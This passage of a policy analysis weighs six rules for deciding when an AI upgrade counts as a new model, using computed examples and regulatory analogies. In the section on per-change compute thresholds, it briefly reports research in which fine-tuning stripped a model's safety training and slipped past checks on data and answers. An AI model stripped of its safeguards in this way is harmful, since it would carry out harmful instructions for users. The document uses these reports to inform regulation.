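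In Gan's main example, the less advanced country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing capacity every six months, so a secret program could move faster the later it began. By month 24, the catch-up time has fallen to 5.74 months.

A shorter catch-up time requires more monitoring to deter cheating. Once it falls below 6.89 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one country. In the main example, the catch-up time falls below that threshold after 18.9 months.

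| Assumption | How long both countries benefit from the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

These figures illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. Gan assumed the value each country places on the agreement, the cost of monitoring and the rate at which computing capacity grows. In the main example, the less advanced country initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, a share Gan derived from other assumptions and did not measure. If the less advanced country had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

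The monitoring cost also includes only resources. It leaves out the risk that inspections expose secrets, which could be the larger objection for a government or company that has to open its data centers. Even so, the example gives a sense of how slow a check can be. START I's 50-day deadline for sharing test data would use up about a quarter of the 6.89 months. A company's regular risk report would be too late if it first disclosed an upgrade seven months after it happened.

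## Which rule would catch the upgrades that matter?

Even evaluators with full access to an AI company could enforce only the line the law draws between an upgraded system and a new one. Lawmakers have at least six ways to draw it. They can count the computing power used in one change, count the total used since the last approval, or measure how much more capable the system has become. They can also list the changes a developer may make without asking, have an official body judge each change, or write rules for the developer instead of the model.

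An upgrade matters here if it makes a system much more capable or much more dangerous, and the two don't always go together. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines companies and individuals who modify other people's models. They can raise the risk by improving a model's abilities or by removing its safeguards.

### Computing power used in one change

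The European Commission's one-third test works this way, as did the fine-tuning limit in California's vetoed SB 1047. The main advantage of this approach is that a company knows roughly how much computing power a training run will take before it starts. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), experts also have fairly authoritative methods for measuring training compute, and data center owners may be able to confirm the figures.

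But dangerous changes can take very little compute. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training at low cost and kept most of its abilities. In one, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, and got past checks on the training data and the model's answers. In another, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. None of these changes would use anywhere near a third of the compute that trained the original model.

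Heim and Koessler want to use compute thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and capability tests to decide which safety measures a model needs. This works fairly well for whole models, because a model trained with little compute is unlikely to be among the most capable. It works much less well for upgrades, because a filter set at one third misses most of the upgrades that deserve a closer look.

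### Total computing power since approval

A running total stops a developer from avoiding a rule by splitting one large upgrade into several small ones. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes one for fine-tuning. The paper addresses a US executive order, since revoked, that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations but left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Under the proposal, fine-tuning would have counted once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, in one round or several.

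The 15% comes from a scaling law, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Measured loss varies by about 1%, so it has to fall by about 2% before anyone can be 95% sure that the model has improved.
2. In the scaling law they use, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15.
3. A 2% fall in loss therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times as much compute. That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

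The reasoning behind New START's 3% limit was similar. In the hypothetical case, 15% of the original compute is 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer plans to use twice that for reinforcement learning.

A weak point of the calculation is that it applies a law about pretraining to fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos thought fine-tuning rarely changed a model's general abilities. That view is hard to hold after OpenAI's models gained 22 points with little change in loss. They also mention an exception in which further training with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute drastically improved a model's performance.

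Total training compute is also hard to count. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether repeated work should count twice when a training run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, and whether experimental training should count if it didn't improve the model. They also ask whether, if a model keeps learning from its users after release, all the computing power it uses becomes training compute. They accept that a regulator could answer these questions, but expect different states to answer them differently and companies to exploit whichever answer suits them.

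Inference compute is a larger problem. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing training-compute threshold attaches a duty to inference compute. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take it into account. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is optimal can usually replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. On the most generous reading of that estimate, the hypothetical developer's 100-fold increase in inference compute would make its model equivalent to one trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If a rule counted this increase, a customer who chose that setting for a single question would turn an approved model into a new one, and it would change back when the next customer chose a lower setting. It seems simpler to test the system at the highest setting the developer offers.

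### Gain in capability over the approved version

The great advantage of measuring a capability gain directly is that its cause doesn't matter. Anthropic's policy uses a version of this test, based on whether a model is "significantly more capable", and Kaplan wants a capability score to supplement any limit on pretraining loss. Williams and colleagues consider improved capability a good proxy for some risks, and likely a better one than the cost of a modification or the size of the company that made it.

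Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* suggests how much a rule about base models alone would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good base models, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models. If it did, and the frontier kept rising by about 14 points a year, developers would gain about 7 points a year without a better base model.

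One drawback is that nobody knows the gain until the developer has made the change. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a rule triggered by dangerous abilities would give companies a reason not to look for them. Both problems are serious for a ban on training but smaller for a license or a waiting period, because the law can let the developer finish the upgrade and delay only its use. If outsiders test both versions, the developer also gains little by not looking for dangerous abilities.

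**The US Clean Air Act shows how an effect-based test can go wrong.** In the 1970s Congress required new power plants to meet modern pollution standards but largely exempted existing plants until their owners modified them, which the Act defines as making a physical or operational change that increases emissions. The exemption spared owners an immediate, expensive refit and was supposed to fade as old plants closed.

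The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also exempted routine maintenance, repair and replacement. Owners then rebuilt aging plants piece by piece and called the work routine. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled against a Wisconsin utility that had planned to replace major parts of an old plant under this exemption. In 2003 the EPA tried to settle the question by treating replacements worth up to 20% of a unit's value as routine. A federal appeals court struck that rule down in 2006 because Congress had written "any physical change" into the law.

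The two sides also fought over how to measure the increase. A refurbished plant may emit no more per hour but run for more hours, and so emit more per year. In 2007, three decades after Congress created the permit program, the Supreme Court allowed the EPA to use the yearly figure. Regulators writing an AI rule would face a similar choice between measuring what a model can do in one attempt and what it can do with 100 times more inference compute.

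The exemption made old plants more valuable to keep. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported that fossil-fuel units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45% of the electricity from all fossil-fuel units but 75% of the sulfur dioxide. A pause on new AI models could likewise make approved models more valuable to keep, and developers would assign their best engineers to whatever improvements the law still allowed.

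### A closed list of permitted changes

A regulator can instead list the changes a developer may make to a model and treat any other change as creating a new one. An engineer who invents an unforeseen technique then has to ask before using it, whereas the other rules catch the technique only once someone notices it.

Westover and Sheffield make the nearest current proposal, which is to limit the computing power that companies use to improve AI. They start from the simplest possible rule, under which all of a company's work counts toward the limit, and then make exceptions for work such as narrow safety work and narrow product development. They would consider dropping these exceptions if policing them proved too hard.

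A closed list will stop many harmless improvements, and companies will describe unlisted work in the listed terms. Supporters can reply that each product can have its own list.

**US medical-device law takes this approach.** Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers propose plans for future changes, which the FDA can approve along with the device. A plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will make and test it, and how it may affect the device's benefits and risks.

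The law also fixes a baseline for comparing new devices with older ones. Many new devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If that older device has a plan, the FDA compares the new one with the version it cleared before the planned changes. Otherwise, changes the FDA had never reviewed individually could become the standard for the next product.

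The ordinary route has that weakness because the older device may itself have qualified by comparison with an even older one. The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to study the system, and in 2011 the institute concluded that clearance by this route was not a finding that a device was safe or effective. The change plans are too recent for a similar verdict. Their clearest limit is that a manufacturer can include only changes it can describe and test in advance. An AI developer could plan a monthly safety patch this way, but probably not a round of reinforcement learning whose results it couldn't predict.

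### Notice to a body that decides case by case

Drug regulators in the EU and the UK sort changes to an approved medicine by risk. According to Williams and colleagues, a manufacturer only has to notify the regulator of a minor change, but needs approval before making a major change that could affect the medicine's safety, quality or effectiveness. They suggest a similar process for AI if frontier models ever need approval before release. An expert body can consider how several changes work together, and can respond to a new technique without waiting for a legislature.

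Aviation regulators require a company that wants to modify a certified design, for example by adding winglets to save fuel, to show how the new part affects the rest of the aircraft. Manufacturers can therefore improve a design for decades without proving again that every unchanged part is safe. If a change is extensive enough, though, regulators may require a completely new certificate.

**The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process.** The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as an amendment to that certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing gave the software about four times as much control over the tail as first planned, and key FAA staff did not know this.

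Two MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after the software acted on false readings, and 346 people died. A US House committee later described Boeing's strong motivation to keep the MAX close to earlier models. The company had promised one airline a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In 2019, an international panel of regulators recommended that authorities judge every change by its effect on the whole aircraft.

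A body that decides case by case is therefore only as good as the information it receives, most of which the applicant supplies. It can also be too accommodating, as the START I commission was when it accepted red paint as evidence of a new missile. But the FAA had the authority to demand more and didn't use it well, which is a reason to give an AI regulator its own testers and a duty to examine the whole system. The regulator would still need judgment, because no formula would have identified the software as the dangerous part of the MAX.

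### Rules that attach to the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of the argument about what counts as a new model by regulating the company. Their example covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The company would regularly disclose whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a serious risk of severe harm. Its legal duty to disclose would be the same whether it called the result a new model, an upgrade or a new product.

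They compare AI developers with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so the law supervises the whole bank. An AI company can likewise make an existing model more dangerous by giving it better software or more computing power, or by guarding it poorly. Company-wide rules also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method or the combined work of hundreds of small models.

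A company might try to escape the spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few developers are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* raises the opposite concern, that thresholds based on company size could cover huge firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold should largely prevent this because it counts only spending on advanced AI development.

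If many smaller companies behind the frontier could one day build a model that helps with biological weapons, a rule for the biggest spenders would miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good solution to this problem, but they think the leading companies would still need special rules.

Their proposal also doesn't remove the classification problem as completely as they suggest, because someone has to decide which gains are substantial enough to disclose between regular reports. Under a disclosure rule, a wrong decision does little harm, since the upgrade appears in the next regular report anyway. But with a pause or waiting period, someone still has to decide which systems must wait.

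The main alternative is to limit the company's activity as a whole, for example by capping the share of its computing power that goes to improving AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that could support such a limit, including how a company divides its computing power and the share of its AI research done by AI. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations check these figures from inside the company.

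### The eight changes under the six rules

To compare the rules, suppose they take these forms:

- **One change:** a change counts as a new model if it uses more than one third of the original compute.
- **Running total:** training since approval may not exceed 15% of the original compute.
- **Capability gain:** the whole system may not score more than 5 points above the approved version on a capability index.
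- **Closed list:** the developer may make only safety patches and repairs of faults.
- **Case by case:** an expert body gets notice of every change and fully reviews those it expects to add more than 5 points, or a large gain in a dangerous field.
- **Developer rules:** the company covers every change in a regular report and discloses large gains at once.

The result depends on how much each change adds. The gains below are assumed, not measured. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year while training compute grew about fourfold. If we credit all of that progress to compute, which overstates compute's effect, a fourfold increase is worth 14 points. Continued pretraining multiplies compute by 1.5, so it adds 14 × ln 1.5 ÷ ln 4, or about 4 points. The new pretraining run uses algorithms that are four times as efficient, so it adds 14 points.

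If the fine-tuning gives a compute-equivalent gain of 5 in one scientific field, the same formula gives about 16 points in that field, or 2 points overall when the field makes up an eighth of the index. The 10 points for reinforcement learning match the range of scores among the three Claude models with nearly equal loss. The figures for tools, scaffolding and inference compute are guesses. The figure for scaffolding is the lowest because scaffolding has added little to strong agents in recent experiments.

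| Change | Assumed gain | One change | Running total | Capability gain | Closed list | Case by case | Developer rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety patch | 0 | Upgrade | Upgrade | Upgrade | Upgrade | Cleared | Next report |
| Browser and code tools | 4 | Upgrade | Upgrade | Upgrade | **New** | Cleared | Next report |
| Scaffolding for 100 copies | 3 | Upgrade | Upgrade | Upgrade | **New** | Cleared | Next report |
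| 100 times more inference compute | 8 | Upgrade | Upgrade | **New** | **New** | **Full review** | Disclosed at once |
| Fine-tuning with 1% | 2 overall, 16 in one field | Upgrade | Upgrade | Upgrade | **New** | Depends on the field | Depends on the field |
| Reinforcement learning with 30% | 10 | Upgrade | **New** | **New** | **New** | **Full review** | Disclosed at once |
| Continued pretraining with 50% | 4 | **New** | **New** | Upgrade | **New** | Probably cleared | Next report |
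| New pretraining run | 14 | **New** | **New** | **New** | **New** | **Full review** | Disclosed at once |

The one-third rule catches the smaller of two training improvements and misses the larger. Continued pretraining adds only 4 points but counts as new because it uses 50% of the original compute, while reinforcement learning adds 10 points and doesn't count because it uses 30%. The running total catches reinforcement learning but still counts continued pretraining as new. Both compute rules miss the extra inference compute, which adds twice as many points as continued pretraining.

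The small fine-tuning run is the most worrying case, because none of the three numerical rules would count it as a new system. A gain of 16 points in one field is more than a year of progress, which may not matter in botany but could in virology. A capability rule therefore needs separate limits for dangerous subjects as well as an overall score.

The closed list stops every change except the patch, including the addition of a browser that the model's customers could connect themselves. The developer rules have the opposite weakness, because they cover all eight changes but stop none of them.

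Each row covers one change made alone. If the gains simply add up, the tools and the scaffolding together add 7 points, so whichever came second would make the system new under the capability rule.

The verdicts also depend on the limit. With a limit of 3 points instead of 5, the tools and the continued pretraining would count as new, and the scaffolding would be exactly at the limit. A limit that low would work only if repeated tests of the same system gave nearly the same score.

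### Combining the rules

The six rules work better together than as alternatives. A spending threshold can decide which companies the law covers, the compute total can decide when a company has to run a capability test, and the test can decide whether the upgraded system needs a new approval. Under this arrangement, passing 15% requires the developer to find out how much the model has improved, but doesn't by itself make the model new.

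Other events should also prompt a test, including new tools, new scaffolding and a large increase in the inference compute the developer allows per task. Tests on a fixed schedule would catch changes that these triggers miss. The regulator would set the limits, settle disputes and examine changes that the tests don't cover well. It would also need a way to check the company's compute figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to do this.

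Under the combined rule, the hypothetical developer could release the safety patch at once. It would have to test the tools and the continued pretraining, and could then release either one but not both, because together they add 8 points. The extra inference compute, the reinforcement learning and the new pretraining run would each need a new approval. The fine-tuning would need approval only if it improved the model in a listed dangerous field.

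Combining rules gives companies more provisions to argue about and regulators more to administer. But the number in each rule matters less than it would alone. For example, a developer that stops training at 14% avoids one test but still faces the next scheduled one.

**The baseline should move only after a full approval.** Otherwise the tools, the scaffolding and the continued pretraining could together add 11 points without a new approval. The Clean Air Act shows the risk of letting companies choose the baseline. Under EPA rules from 2002, a power company could compare a modified plant's emissions with those of any two consecutive years in the previous five, including the dirtiest.

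A fixed baseline would have very different effects under a license and a pause. If upgrades alone add 7 points a year, as Ivanov's result suggests, a developer would use up a 5-point allowance in about eight months, with a confidence interval of roughly six months to a year. Under a license, the developer would then apply for another approval, which seems a tolerable burden for a company of that size. Under a long pause, no approval is available, so the same limit would stop nearly all improvement from then on. Governments that wanted this result could keep the limit. Others might let the allowance grow slowly each year, as long as they set the rate in advance.

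### Urgent safety patches

A patch for a newly discovered fault shouldn't wait in a queue behind major upgrades. The simplest solution is to let the developer release it immediately and notify the regulator within a few days, as drug manufacturers do with minor changes.

The exception needs limits, since a developer could hide an upgrade inside a patch. The regulator could cap the patch's training at, say, 0.1% of the original compute, or 5 × 10^23 FLOP for the hypothetical model. This compute would still count toward the running total. The developer would have to keep the previous weights to be able to undo the patch. Permission would lapse after 30 days unless a quick test showed no noticeable rise in capability.

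The test should cover the model's other safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data has accidentally weakened safeguards, so a patch against one kind of harmful request could make the model more willing to answer another. A separate filter would avoid this risk where one works.

### Small developers

Most people who modify models are not frontier developers. Williams and colleagues count more than 900,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. They also count more than 18,000 organizations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service by late 2023. If everyone who modifies a model had to test every change, many would give up or ignore the law, and the regulator could not check them all.

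A compute rule automatically exempts most of these upgrades. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $100 million. At that price, 15% of the hypothetical model's compute would cost $75 million, and even the 1% fine-tuning would cost $5 million. But an upgrade like WebGPT's, using 0.01% of the compute, would cost only about $50,000, and a change that removes safeguards could cost less.

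Putting the whole duty on the original developer also has problems. Williams and colleagues expect that some rules for the original developer will be necessary, such as requiring it to consider likely modifications in its risk assessment. But they warn that a developer held responsible for its customers' changes may ban useful ones or watch its customers too closely. Once a developer has published the weights, it has little control over such changes. If the law restricts only the original developer, that company could set up a subsidiary to do the forbidden fine-tuning.

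They therefore sketch a narrow rule for people who modify models, to use if guidance and duties on the original developers prove insufficient. It would apply only if the original model was already regulated, and only to modifiers who had knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reason to believe they had made it unacceptably dangerous. Warning signs would include much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or a large amount of training compute. Modifiers covered by the rule would register with the regulator and show that the risk had not risen too far or that they had reduced it.

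This rule would leave nearly all small developers alone, including one that taught a regulated model to write better legal summaries. It would catch a two-person company that removed the model's safeguards for $1,000, if the regulator found out. But it relies on developers who modify a model to judge their own changes, and many of them know too little about the original model to do that well. The original developer would have to tell them which changes it had tested and which it considered dangerous.
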